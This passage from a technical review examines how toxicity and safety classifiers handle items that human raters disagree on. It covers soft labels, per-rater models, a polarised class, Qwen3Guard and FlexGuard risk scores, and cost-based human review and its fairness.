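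In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared majority and soft labels more directly, using HateXplain, whose posts have three raters each, and HateBRXplain, a set of Brazilian Instagram comments with two raters each. They trained two kinds of model that also learn from the words raters highlighted. SRA learns to give weight to the highlighted words while it learns the labels, whereas MRP learns to predict hidden highlights before it learns the labels. The table shows accuracy against the majority label and the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the raters' votes, where lower is better.

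| Dataset and model | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, soft labels | Divergence, majority labels | Divergence, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain, SRA | 69.6% | 68.7% | 0.180 | 0.118 |
| HateXplain, MRP | 70.4% | 70.4% | 0.125 | 0.139 |
| HateBRXplain, SRA | 90.4% | 89.6% | 0.061 | 0.049 |
| HateBRXplain, MRP | 90.2% | 91.8% | 0.056 | 0.064 |

Soft labels brought SRA's predictions closer to the raters' votes but lowered its accuracy by about one point. They moved MRP's predictions slightly further from the votes, although soft labels are meant to bring them closer. The table shows one soft-label version of each model, and another soft-label version of MRP had an accuracy of only 71.4% on the Brazilian comments. Muscato and colleagues changed the highlights from majority to soft along with the labels and used a single random seed, so the effect of the labels alone is uncertain.

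Broader comparisons are more favourable to training on disagreement. *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2025) found that training on separate votes or on soft labels often performed best across several measures. The final version covers 14 training methods and six datasets. *On the Interplay between Human Label Variation and Model Fairness* (2026), by the same researchers, found that methods that keep disagreement can make models fairer than majority labels do, but only in some configurations.

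Soft labels are a sensible default because they need only vote counts, but they do not distinguish "cannot say" from "no consensus". A target of 0.5 could come from ten raters who all guessed because a recording broke off, or from ten who were sure of their answers but split evenly. If the form has an unsure option, a developer can use three target shares (toxic, unsure and non-toxic) instead of one. Ten unsure votes then give 0, 1 and 0, while an even split between confident raters gives 0.5, 0 and 0.5. The loss becomes −Σ t ln q, summed over the three answers, where t is the target share and q is the model's score, and training pulls each score towards its share. None of these studies tests this on toxicity data, but existing methods are enough if the data keeps "unsure" separate.

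### Predicting each rater

A soft label records how many people objected but not who they were. If the same few raters always object to jokes about religion, a classifier could learn that pattern only from data that links each vote to a rater.

In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) built a model that predicts each rater's answer separately. BERT turns each post into a list of 768 numbers. A separate small layer for each rater turns this shared list into the probability that the rater would answer "hate speech". The loss for a post is the sum of the cross-entropies for only the people who rated it. Suppose two raters answered "hate speech" and one did not, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 of answering "hate speech". The loss is then −ln 0.8 − ln 0.6 − ln 0.7, or 1.09. To label a new post, the model predicts every rater's answer and takes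 the majority.

They tested it on the Gab Hate Corpus, 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen people rated the posts, about three per post, and each person rated 4,807 on average. The models had to predict the majority label:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 49.5% | 68.8% | 57.3% |
| A separate model for each rater | 64.0% | 46.1% | 53.5% |
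| Shared model with a layer for each rater | 59.0% | 60.0% | 59.5% |

Separate models did worst, presumably because each was trained only on the posts that one rater had labeled. They took 158 minutes to train, compared with 22 for the shared model and 21 for the one that used majority labels.

F1 rose by only two points, but the errors changed much more. For every 100 hateful posts, the majority-label model caught about 69 and wrongly flagged about 70 others, while the shared model caught 60 and wrongly flagged about 42. The shared model therefore produced 40% fewer false positives but missed nine more hateful posts. Raising the majority-label model's threshold might have produced much of the same change, so the fairest measure of the improvement is F1 with each model at its best threshold.

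The predicted answers also show where people are likely to disagree. Davani and colleagues measured this by the variance, p(1 − p), where p is the share of raters predicted to say "hate speech". It averaged 0.04 for posts that the model correctly left unflagged and 0.20 for its false positives, the same as a 13 to 5 vote. The false positives were therefore mostly posts where the predicted answers were split. However, an ordinary model that they trained to predict the amount of disagreement directly did about as well, so a developer who only wants to find contentious posts does not need a layer for each rater.

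High variance does not identify every mistake. Every human who rated "It's OK to be a Nazi!!" called it hate speech, but only 44% of the predicted raters did, so the model did not flag it.

The method works less well when raters have labelled few items. Davani and colleagues also tried it on GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments in which 82 raters had marked emotions. Six raters had contributed fewer than 100 labels, and some had never marked a particular emotion. The shared model outperformed the majority-label model on only two of six emotions. After the researchers removed raters with 1,000 labels or fewer, it did better on four, although the ranges of results still overlapped. Civil Comments has almost 9,000 raters, and many presumably labelled too few comments to train a separate layer for each of them.

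### Using what a rater did before

Later systems avoid this problem by giving the model a description of each rater instead of learning a separate layer for each one. Jaggi, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree*, used a dataset in which each person had rated only 20 sentences for toxicity, from 0 to 4. They wrote out a rater's earlier ratings, survey answers about online habits, and demographic details next to the new sentence. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large model converted this text into numbers, and a small network used them to predict the rating.

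With the sentence alone, the average prediction was 0.75 points away from the person's actual rating. Adding demographics alone reduced the error to 0.71, survey answers alone to 0.70, and earlier ratings alone to 0.66. Adding all three reduced it to 0.61. The gains were not entirely consistent, since earlier ratings plus survey answers gave 0.69, worse than earlier ratings alone. But information about the rater helped every model that received it as text. A version that instead learned a list of numbers for each rater from scratch barely improved on its baseline, probably because 20 ratings are too few.

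Systems that used raters' earlier answers also did well in a competition. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third Learning with Disagreements shared task, in which 15 teams submitted predictions. Teams predicted the shares of votes on each item in one part and each rater's answer in the other. Opt-ICL came first in both parts. It gave a large language model as many of a rater's earlier answers as would fit in the prompt. DeMeVa, which came second in both, gave its language model ten examples per rater. The top three systems all predicted individual raters' answers first and then added them up to get the shares.

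The results varied greatly with the number of raters. In a set of social media exchanges, where 506 people had judged whether replies were ironic, Opt-ICL predicted individual answers with an error rate of 28.9%. Always giving the most frequent answer had an error rate of 31.6%, and no other team did significantly better than that. In a set of sentence pairs, where the same four people had labelled the items and explained their answers, the best system, twinhter, reduced the error rate from 34.5% to 12.4%. The organisers credit the explanations for part of this success. A platform has no such explanations for a new comment, so toxicity classifiers may not gain as much.

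The vote shares were easier to predict. On the irony data, Opt-ICL's average Manhattan distance from the true shares was 0.422. With two possible answers, this distance counts each error twice, so the predicted share of "ironic" votes was off by 0.21 on average. A baseline that always predicts the most frequent distribution was off by 0.26.

These results provide little direct evidence about toxicity, because the four datasets covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrases and logical inference, whereas the 2023 edition had focused on misogyny, hate speech and offensive language. Every rater in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not show whether the systems can predict a new rater's answers. This matters to a platform because almost none of its users will have rated items in the classifier's training data.

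Opt-ICL found that raters' earlier answers produced large gains, while their demographic details had a negligible effect. But another study, which trained a smaller model, found that nationality and ethnicity helped. For builders still collecting data, a rater code that links each person's votes is probably more useful than a demographic questionnaire, and it reveals less about the raters.

A model that predicts each rater's yes-or-no answer cannot distinguish comments that raters cannot judge ("cannot say") from comments they disagree about ("no consensus"), and developers want to tell these apart. If raters guess when they cannot tell, the model learns their guesses. If raters could also answer "unsure", the model could predict that most would choose it for one comment and that they would split between "toxic" and "not toxic" on another. Neither the Gab data nor the 20-sentence ratings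 included an "unsure" option.

### An extra class for polarised items

Pavlopoulos and Likas (2024), in *Polarized Opinion Detection Improves the Detection of Toxic Language*, assign a separate class to items that divide raters. They identify these items with the normalised distance from unimodality (nDFU), which measures whether the votes form one peak or several.

The normalized distance from unimodality (nDFU) requires answers that have an order. If the votes have only one peak, the vote shares never rise moving outwards from the answer with the most votes in either direction. The distance from unimodality is the largest such rise from one answer to the next. Dividing it by the share at the highest peak gives the nDFU, which lies between 0 and 1.

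Suppose ten raters use the Civil Comments scale:

| Answer | Votes | Share | Change from the previous answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not toxic | 5 | 0.5 | Highest peak |
| Hard to say | 1 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Toxic | 3 | 0.3 | +0.2 |
| Very toxic | 1 | 0.1 | −0.2 |

The largest rise is 0.2, so the nDFU is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. (The algorithm as printed skips the first answer on the scale when the highest peak is further up, so it would miss some splits. Anyone who implements it should include that answer.)

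nDFU depends heavily on the middle option. Nine "not toxic" votes and one "toxic" vote give an nDFU of 0.11, because the share of votes rises from 0 at "hard to say" to 0.1 at "toxic". If one of the nine had answered "hard to say" instead, the nDFU would be 0. On a form with only two answers it is always 0, even when the vote splits five to five, because a dip between two peaks requires a third option.

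For training, Pavlopoulos and Likas put every item with an nDFU above a cut-off into the extra class, "polarised", and keep the majority label for the rest. The classifier then learns three classes, with a loss of −ln q, where q is the probability it gives the correct class. At prediction time, they ignore the extra class and choose whichever of the other two scores higher. A comment that scores 0.25 for civil, 0.45 for polarised and 0.30 for toxic is therefore labelled toxic. The extra class affects the result only by keeping disputed items out of the other two classes during training.

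Compared with an ordinary two-class classifier, this raised F1, averaged over the two classes, on all three datasets they tried:

| Dataset | Two classes | With the extra class |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments (a sample) | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Wikipedia comments | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Attitudes, a small set of posts | 0.58 | 0.64 |

Pavlopoulos and Likas report that the differences are statistically significant. The six-point gain comes from a dataset with only 313 training posts, so the one-point gains are a better guide to what developers can expect. They tuned the cut-off on posts with an nDFU of 0 and saw smaller improvements on posts with a higher nDFU, which most need a better classifier.

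Dropping the polarised posts might work almost as well as adding the extra class. When Pavlopoulos and Likas removed them from the two-class classifier's training data, its performance stayed the same on the Wikipedia comments and Attitudes, even with half as many training posts. They did not report a direct comparison of the two approaches, and a gain of one point would be small given the added complexity.

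A classifier can also put clearly toxic posts in the extra class. In the Civil Comments sample, with a cut-off of 0, 3,619 of 10,000 test posts counted as polarised and only 316 as toxic. When the classifier was free to choose any of the three classes, it labelled 204 of those 316 toxic posts "polarised" and only 37 "toxic". A developer should therefore check recall on toxic posts before showing the extra class to users or moderators. Leonardelli and colleagues report that BERT also performed poorly when they trained it to sort tweets into offensive, not offensive and ambiguous.

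With an unsure option in the middle of the scale, the nDFU treats "cannot say" and "no consensus" differently. A comment with ten "hard to say" votes has a single peak and an nDFU of 0, while one with five votes at each end of the scale has an nDFU of 1. But the method has no suitable class for the first comment. It counts only "toxic" and "very toxic" votes as toxic, so the comment goes into the civil class, and the classifier learns that a comment nobody could judge is harmless. A fourth class would solve this if there were enough examples, but "hard to say" made up 0.5% of ratings in the Civil Comments data that Pavlopoulos and Likas used. (They could evidently separate these votes from "not toxic" votes, which Guerdan and colleagues could not do with the public release.) Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier from Alibaba, also has a class between safe and unsafe, called "controversial", but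 it is for content whose harmfulness depends on context or policy, not for split votes.

### Matching the treatment to the cause

All of these studies grouped items by their votes and not by the reason the votes were split, so none shows that a treatment works for a particular cause. The random-label experiment by Leonardelli and colleagues comes closest, because the cause was known. It shows that dropping items clearly helps when their labels are pure noise. With random labels on the 3–2 tweets, the full training set gave an F1 of 0.719, and removing those tweets raised it to 0.755.

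A proper test would take a few hundred disputed items, group them by the cause of the disagreement (known from repeat ratings, added context and explanations), apply each treatment to each group, and compare false positive rates at the same recall. Until someone does this, most of the matches below rest on reasoning about what each target teaches the classifier. Missing context, missing background knowledge and gaps in the rules are not in the table because builders should fix those by relabelling before training. Builders should also give the classifier any context that the raters needed.

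| Why the item is unclear | Treatment that fits | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| The deciding fact is unavailable | A "cannot say" class, or a soft label with its own share for "unsure" | No |
| Individual raters are unsure about a borderline item | A soft label | Partly, but on votes that do not record doubt |
| Raters slipped or skimmed | Label it again, or drop it | Partly, with random labels in place of real mistakes |
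| Raters have different standards, and each labelled thousands of items | One output per rater | Partly, on the Gab posts |
| Raters have different standards, and each labelled few items | Rater histories if the votes have rater codes, otherwise a soft label or an extra class | Partly, without checking that standards caused the splits |

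## Acting on unclear items in a live system

No matter how a developer trains a classifier, some comments will fall between clearly toxic and clearly harmless, and a live system has to handle them immediately. It can allow a comment, block it, show it behind a warning label or pass it to a human moderator. Some systems put these comments in a third class, some return a risk score and let each platform choose the cut-off, and some abstain and leave the decision to a person.

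### A "controversial" class

Qwen3Guard, the Alibaba classifier with a "controversial" class between "safe" and "unsafe", checks users' prompts to language models and the models' replies. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a strict mode, which treats controversial texts as unsafe, and a loose mode, which treats them as safe.

The developers had few controversial examples to train on, so they created the label automatically:

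1. They split their 1.19 million training examples into two halves.
2. On each half they trained a strict model and a loose model, using different mixes of safe and unsafe examples.
3. They used each pair of models to label the half it had not trained on.
4. They marked a text "controversial" if the strict and loose models disagreed about it.

The developers' description of step 2 contradicts their earlier finding that doubling the share of safe examples made a model more permissive. They write that the strict model got extra safe examples and the loose model extra unsafe ones, which should have the opposite of the intended effect. They probably swapped the two models' names. This would not change the labels, because the method labels a text controversial whenever the models disagree, but anyone copying the method should check which model flags more.

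For an ideal model trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, doubling the safe examples halves the predicted odds that a text is unsafe, and doubling the unsafe ones doubles those odds. If both resulting models flag texts at even odds or higher, the loose model, trained with extra safe examples, flags texts that the original model gave at least a 67% probability of being unsafe. The strict model, trained with extra unsafe examples, flags those given at least 33%. "Controversial" then means an original score between 33% and 67%. The developers tuned their mixes on validation data, so their actual range will differ, but the class is essentially a band of middling scores.

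The "controversial" label therefore records disagreement between two models, not between raters, while the "polarised" class comes from people's votes. A joke that splits raters evenly is still labelled "unsafe" if both models call it unsafe, and a misspelt insult that every rater recognises is labelled "controversial" if the models disagree about it.

The best mode depends on the policy behind the test labels. The table gives F1 for the largest Qwen3Guard model on English prompts, next to PolyGuard, a rival that has no such modes:

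| Benchmark | Qwen3Guard, strict | Qwen3Guard, loose | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 | 71.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 | 74.1 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 | 90.3 |
| Average of all seven benchmarks | 86.2 | 86.3 | 87.0 |

The developers report an average of 90.0, using the better mode's score on each benchmark. Averaging the scores in their table gives about 86 for either mode alone, slightly below PolyGuard. Comparing the 90.0 with PolyGuard's average is unfair because PolyGuard had only one mode. The 90.0 is still a reasonable guide for a platform that knows which mode suits its rules, which it could find out from a few hundred labelled examples.

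The developers also trained a smaller model without the extra class. It averaged 85.8 on the same benchmarks, while the version with the class averaged 85.6 in strict mode and 85.1 in loose mode. The class lets one model serve two policies, but it doesn't make the classifier more accurate under one fixed policy. On ToxicChat, the loose mode raised F1 from 71.1 to 80.9.

### A risk score with adjustable cut-offs

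*OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) criticises Qwen3Guard's modes as all or nothing. A platform must accept or reject all controversial texts together, even if it wants to be strict about violence and lenient about politics, and sending them to human reviewers is expensive. Wang and Li's own classifier takes a list of categories and a cut-off with every request.

It calculates the probability that a text is unsafe from the scores the model gives to "safe" and "unsafe" as the first word of its answer:

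p = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe)).

If the scores are 1.2 for "unsafe" and 0.8 for "safe", p is 0.60. A platform with a cut-off of 0.5 would block the text, and one with a cut-off of 0.7 would allow it.

Wang and Li's criticism of the two modes is fair, but parts of their comparison are wrong. They describe the "controversial" label as validated by humans, although models produced it. They also list an F1 of 91.6 for Qwen3Guard's loose mode on the English part of a multilingual benchmark, where Alibaba reports 74.8. Their company sells customised versions of their classifier, so someone outside the company should check its reported lead (an average of 87.1 on six English prompt benchmarks, against 85.1 for PolyGuard).

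Wang and Li also argue that nobody can adjust Qwen3Guard's cut-off, because it answers in text. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, did so anyway, using the same formula, to test whether moving the cut-off is enough. They built a benchmark of 2,000 prompts and 2,000 replies, each with a severity from "benign" to "extreme", and defined three levels of strictness:

| Strictness | Severities that count as unsafe | Share of the benchmark | Default FlexGuard cut-off |
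|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Low, moderate, high, extreme | 50% | 20 |
| Moderate | Moderate, high, extreme | 37.5% | 40 |
| Loose | High, extreme | 25% | 60 |

Their own classifier, FlexGuard, returns a risk score from 0 to 100. To train it, they had a large language model score existing examples using a written rubric with a 20-point band for each severity level. They then rescaled each score r to fit the example's original label, using 0.4r if the label was "safe" and 40 + 0.6r if it was "unsafe", so a score of 50 became either 20 or 70.

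FlexGuard first learned to imitate these scores and the reasons for them. Reinforcement learning then gave it 1 point for the right category of harm, −1 for the wrong one, and between −2 and 2 points for the score. The score reward is 2 − 4d/m, where d is the error and m is the largest possible error for that target. If the target is 70 and the model answers 60, the reward is 2 − 4 × 10/70, or 1.43. Without the score reward, average F1 on prompts fell from 81.8 to 69.7.

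The results below use separate cut-offs for each level of strictness, chosen on validation data:

| | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, Qwen3Guard | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 |
| Prompts, FlexGuard | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 |
| Replies, Qwen3Guard | 69.2 | 81.2 | 79.5 |
| Replies, FlexGuard | 75.8 | 82.7 | 82.4 |

FlexGuard also had the best averages of all the systems tested. On replies it averaged 80.3, against 77.4 for OpenAI's GPT-5. (Ding and colleagues write that this lead is 9.64%, but their own table puts it below 4%.)

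Ding and colleagues conclude that moving an ordinary classifier's cut-off does not give stable results, but the benchmark's composition could explain much of Qwen3Guard's decline on prompts. Half of the prompts are unsafe at the strict level and only a quarter at the loose level, and F1 falls when unsafe items are rarer. A classifier that catches 83% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flags 17% of safe ones would have an F1 of 83 at the strict level and 71 at the loose level. FlexGuard's 78.3 is well above 71, so it probably does separate the most severe prompts better. Composition also can't explain why Qwen3Guard does worst on replies at the strict level, where its F1 of 69.2 is barely above the 66.7 it would get by flagging everything.

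FlexGuard may have had an advantage on this benchmark because the language model that scored its training data may also have drafted the benchmark's severity labels, which people then corrected. Ding and colleagues report the same agreement with humans for the scoring model and the drafting model (69.9% on prompts and 63.2% on replies). On existing public benchmarks for prompts, FlexGuard and Qwen3Guard's loose mode both averaged 84.0.

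FlexGuard's score measures severity, so a middling score doesn't mean that an item is unclear. For example, everyone may agree that a comment is mildly rude. The Spanish clip "if I defeat him and kill him" is a serious threat if the speaker means it and harmless if they are reading from the Bible, so a score of 50 would be wrong either way.

### When a review is worth its cost

The third option is to abstain and ask a person. Suppose a classifier gives a comment a probability p of being toxic, and the probabilities are well calibrated, so that 40% of comments with a score of 0.4 are toxic. Let A be the cost of allowing a toxic comment, B the cost of blocking a harmless one and R the cost of a review. If reviewers are always right, the expected costs are:

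- allow: pA
- block: (1 − p)B
- review: R

Review is the cheapest of the three when R is less than both pA and (1 − p)B, which means

R/A < p < 1 − R/B.

With R = 1, A = 4 and B = 5, the system should allow comments that score below 0.25, send those between 0.25 and 0.80 to reviewers, and block those above 0.80. Without reviewers, it should block comments that score above B/(A + B), or about 0.56, and allow the rest.

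A warning label fits the same calculation. Suppose it costs 1 on a harmless comment and 1.5 on a toxic one, because some readers will open the comment anyway:

| Probability of "toxic" | Allow | Block | Label | Review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 4.5 | 1.05 | 1 | Allow |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 1.20 | 1 | Review |
| 0.7 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 1.35 | 1 | Review |
| 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.5 | 1.45 | 1 | Block |

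If no reviewer is free, a label is the cheapest choice for the two middle comments.

Reviewers also make mistakes, most often on unclear items. If a reviewer is wrong with probability e, the cost of a review rises to R + e(pA + (1 − p)B). For the comment with a score of 0.4, that is 1 + 4.6e, which exceeds the cost of allowing it when e is above 13%. When the deciding fact is missing, a reviewer who has only the classifier's input can do little more than guess. Reviewing "cannot say" items therefore makes sense mainly if the reviewer can see more, such as the rest of the thread or recording.

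Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, added a cost rule to a system in which a language model moderates content. A second, simpler model uses the language model's token probabilities and stated confidence to predict whether its answer is correct. If the predicted chance is too low, a person decides. The researchers, most of whom work at the company Zefr, estimated the cost of a mistake from the customers it would drive away, and set the cost of a review at about 64% of that.

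At this ratio, review is never the lowest-cost option for a plain yes-or-no decision. When both kinds of mistake cost the same, the range R/A < p < 1 − R/B exists only if a review costs less than half as much as a mistake. The formula that Bachar and colleagues print understates the cost of review, because it adds a cost for every missed error and also subtracts a credit for every error caught. Suppose a mistake costs 1 and an answer has a 40% chance of being wrong. Trusting the answer has an expected cost of 0.40 and reviewing it costs 0.64, but the printed formula gives the review a cost of 0.64 − 0.40 = 0.24.

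Bachar and colleagues report a better trade-off between accuracy and cost than earlier methods, and say the ranking of methods stays the same at other cost ratios. They may well be right, but a platform should recalculate the savings with its own costs before hiring reviewers.

More usefully for unclear items, the language model can give a reason for not deciding. Besides "yes" and "no", it can answer "inconclusive evidence", for example when part of a transcript is missing, or "inconclusive definition", when the rules don't cover the case. The system sends evidence problems to senior reviewers and uses definition problems to update the guidelines. Most datasets lack similar separate boxes for unclear items. Senior reviewers would still need the missing evidence, though, and the model's reason could be wrong. Developers could test this by taking items that are clear in context, removing the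 context, and checking whether the model answers "inconclusive evidence".

### Choosing what to review

Most platforms have a fixed number of moderators, so they must choose which comments to send them. A common approach is to send the comments with the highest toxicity scores first. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) compared this with a queue ordered by uncertainty, p(1 − p), where p is the toxicity score and uncertainty is highest at p = 0.5. A comment with a score of 0.5 has an uncertainty of 0.25, so it goes ahead of one with a score of 0.9, whose uncertainty is 0.09.

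They trained classifiers on Wikipedia comments and tested them on other Wikipedia comments and on Civil Comments. Each classifier sent between 0.1% and 20% of comments to a simulated moderator who always gave the correct label. The accuracy of the whole system is then

combined accuracy = classifier accuracy + α × review efficiency,

where α is the share of comments reviewed and review efficiency is the share of those that the classifier would have got wrong. If a classifier is 92% accurate and moderators review 10% of comments, of which it would have got 40% wrong, the combined accuracy is 96%.

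Ordering the queue by uncertainty raised review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points. It raised the combined system's AUC by only about 0.01, but on the Wikipedia comments no change to the classifier raised it as much. When moderators could review a large share of comments, ordering by toxicity still gave a lower combined AUC but caught up in review efficiency, probably because many of the classifier's mistakes were false positives, which have high toxicity scores.

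Assuming that moderators are always right favours the uncertainty queue, since many of the comments it selects also divide people. If moderators get a share e of the reviewed comments wrong, the gain in accuracy is α × (review efficiency − e). In the example above, an e of 20% reduces the combined accuracy from 96% to 94%, and an e of 40% removes the gain. A moderator who goes by personal opinion could easily get 40% wrong on comments that split the public 60/40. Detailed rules would help, as they did for the raters in Röttger and colleagues' experiment. Kivlichan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test real moderators.

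Language models may make reviews faster. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes an approach in which models decide easy cases alone and give human experts reasons to consider in hard ones. When a model drafted labels and reasons for the FlexGuard benchmark, annotators went from about 25 items an hour to 90. Some of that increase could come from annotators accepting labels they would not have chosen themselves. Platforms can check for this by hiding the draft on a random sample of items and comparing those decisions with the rest.

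### Why a prediction set does not prove ambiguity

Another way to choose comments for review is conformal prediction, which turns a classifier's score into a set of possible labels. In *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024) sent a comment to a moderator whenever its set contained both "toxic" and "non-toxic".

The method needs labelled comments that the classifier was not trained on. For each one, the developer calculates 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to the correct label, then finds the value q that about 90% of the results are at or below. For a new comment, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 1 − q. If q is 0.7, a label needs a probability of at least 0.3. A comment with a 0.4 probability of "toxic" gets both labels, and one with 0.9 gets only "toxic".

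These sets contain the correct label about 90% of the time if the new comments resemble the earlier ones. That rate is an average over all comments and isn't guaranteed for any particular one. The label counted as correct is only the majority vote.

Villate-Castillo and colleagues tested whether a set with both labels indicates that a comment is ambiguous. In Civil Comments, among comments with at least ten raters, two-label sets were only weakly correlated with disagreement among the raters (0.24 to 0.28). With their basic method, the classifier would have been wrong about 41% of the comments it sent for review and right about the other 59%.

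The number of two-label sets depends on the classifier as much as on the comments. If a better classifier gives the correct label a probability above 0.5 on more than 90% of comments, q falls below 0.5. Each label then needs a probability above 0.5, so no comment can get both, even though the raters are as divided as before. Some comments would get no label at all.

Villate-Castillo and colleagues also trained their classifier to predict disagreement directly, measured as 1 − 2|a − 0.5|, where a is the share of raters who said "toxic". A comment with four toxic votes out of ten therefore scores 0.8. This training raised the correlation between predicted and actual disagreement to as much as 0.47. But when they set the system to catch 85% of the disputed comments, it also flagged at least 55% of the others, which is too many for most review teams.

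In *The Ghost Annotator* (June 2026), Lai, Urbinati and colleagues tested whether language models are uncertain about the same posts that people disagree on. They used four models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters and four datasets with graded ratings for hate speech, violence, offensiveness or acceptability. They used the score behind prediction sets, which measures how unusual a label looks compared with earlier examples, without building the sets themselves.

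The models' uncertainty rose with disagreement among raters but did not fully match it. Lai and colleagues also counted "ghost predictions", ratings that none of a post's raters had chosen, and found that the larger models were more confident in them than the smaller ones. A confident answer is therefore poor evidence that people would agree with it, and a two-label set is also poor evidence of disagreement.

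How often a model makes ghost predictions depends partly on the number of raters. In the dataset with about 32 raters per post, the raters used 92% of the available ratings on an average post, so a random guess would be a ghost prediction 8% of the time. With five or six raters per post, a random guess would be one 42% of the time. Some ghost predictions would presumably match someone's opinion if more people had rated the post.

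Lai and colleagues also report that the models were least similar to young men from Sub-Saharan Africa and most similar to women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. They suspect that the text used to train the models underrepresents African views. The evidence for this is thin because the comparison reduces each rater and each model to three numbers, and the results are almost identical for every model, which could be a product of the method. When the researchers built the models' profiles from the same dataset as the raters', the pattern varied from model to model.

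### Who bears the errors

Even a system with human review needs a default for unclear comments, because each one is either visible or hidden while it waits. Suppose a platform receives 100,000 comments a day, of which 2,500 are unclear and 40% of those are toxic. Blocking the unclear comments hides 1,500 harmless ones, and allowing them leaves 1,000 toxic ones up. Reviewing all 2,500 at 45 seconds each would take about 31 hours a day. If the queue is long, a hidden comment may appear only after the conversation has ended, which is little better for its writer than blocking it.

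Blocking unclear items by default mostly harms people who joke, quote abuse to criticise it or use reclaimed slurs, and it can raise the false positive rate for comments that mention a group. Allowing them by default harms readers, especially those the comments attack. Both policies may harm the same people. For example, blocking the clip "you just gotta stop being gay" may silence a gay speaker who is mocking the idea, while allowing it may expose gay listeners to a speaker who means it.

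The effect of allowing unclear items can also differ by language. On RTP-LX, a multilingual set of prompts, switching Qwen3Guard from strict to loose mode lowered F1 from 92.1 to 74.8 in English and from 88.4 to 43.5 in Arabic. Loose mode only removes flags, so F1 can fall only if the system misses more harmful prompts. A platform that allows "controversial" content by default would therefore probably protect its Arabic-speaking users less than its English-speaking ones.

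Human review can also affect some users more than others. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) examines messages that mix English with another language. Its test system compares the decision on each message with the decision on a plain English version, and sends the message to a person if the two decisions differ. This catches unstable decisions, but people who mix languages may wait longer for their posts to appear. The paper warns that sending these messages to human reviewers can create new problems of fairness and workload.

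In *How do you feel?*, Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues (2023) surveyed 160 social media users about decisions by an imaginary platform. Users minded more when the platform acted against a harmless post than when it missed a hateful one. The researchers turned such ratings into a cut-off. If wrongly blocking a post is γ times as bad as correctly blocking one is good, the system should block only when the estimated probability that a post is hateful is at least γ/(γ + 1), which is 75% for γ = 3.

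This formula assumes that a review does no harm, although Lammerts and colleagues say elsewhere that it harms users because hateful posts stay visible while they await review. If a review does as much harm as a correct block does good, the cut-off for γ = 3 falls to 50%, and the system blocks more posts without human review.

The survey gives only limited support for allowing unclear comments by default. The researchers left out replies and tweets with mentions or links because their context was unclear, so participants saw few of the posts that cause the most trouble. An average over all users also doesn't show what the targets of hate speech would prefer.

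The right default also depends on whether there is a later check. A chatbot can accept a borderline question and still block a harmful answer, so allowing the question does little harm, but a public comment reaches its readers at once. Platforms could hold possible threats for review and allow unclear comments that insult nobody in particular, since a missed threat can do much more harm.

Appeals and user reports are a biased measure of how well a default works, because many people never appeal or report. A platform would learn more by sending moderators a random sample of the unclear comments it blocked and allowed, with their context, and comparing error rates by language and group mentioned.
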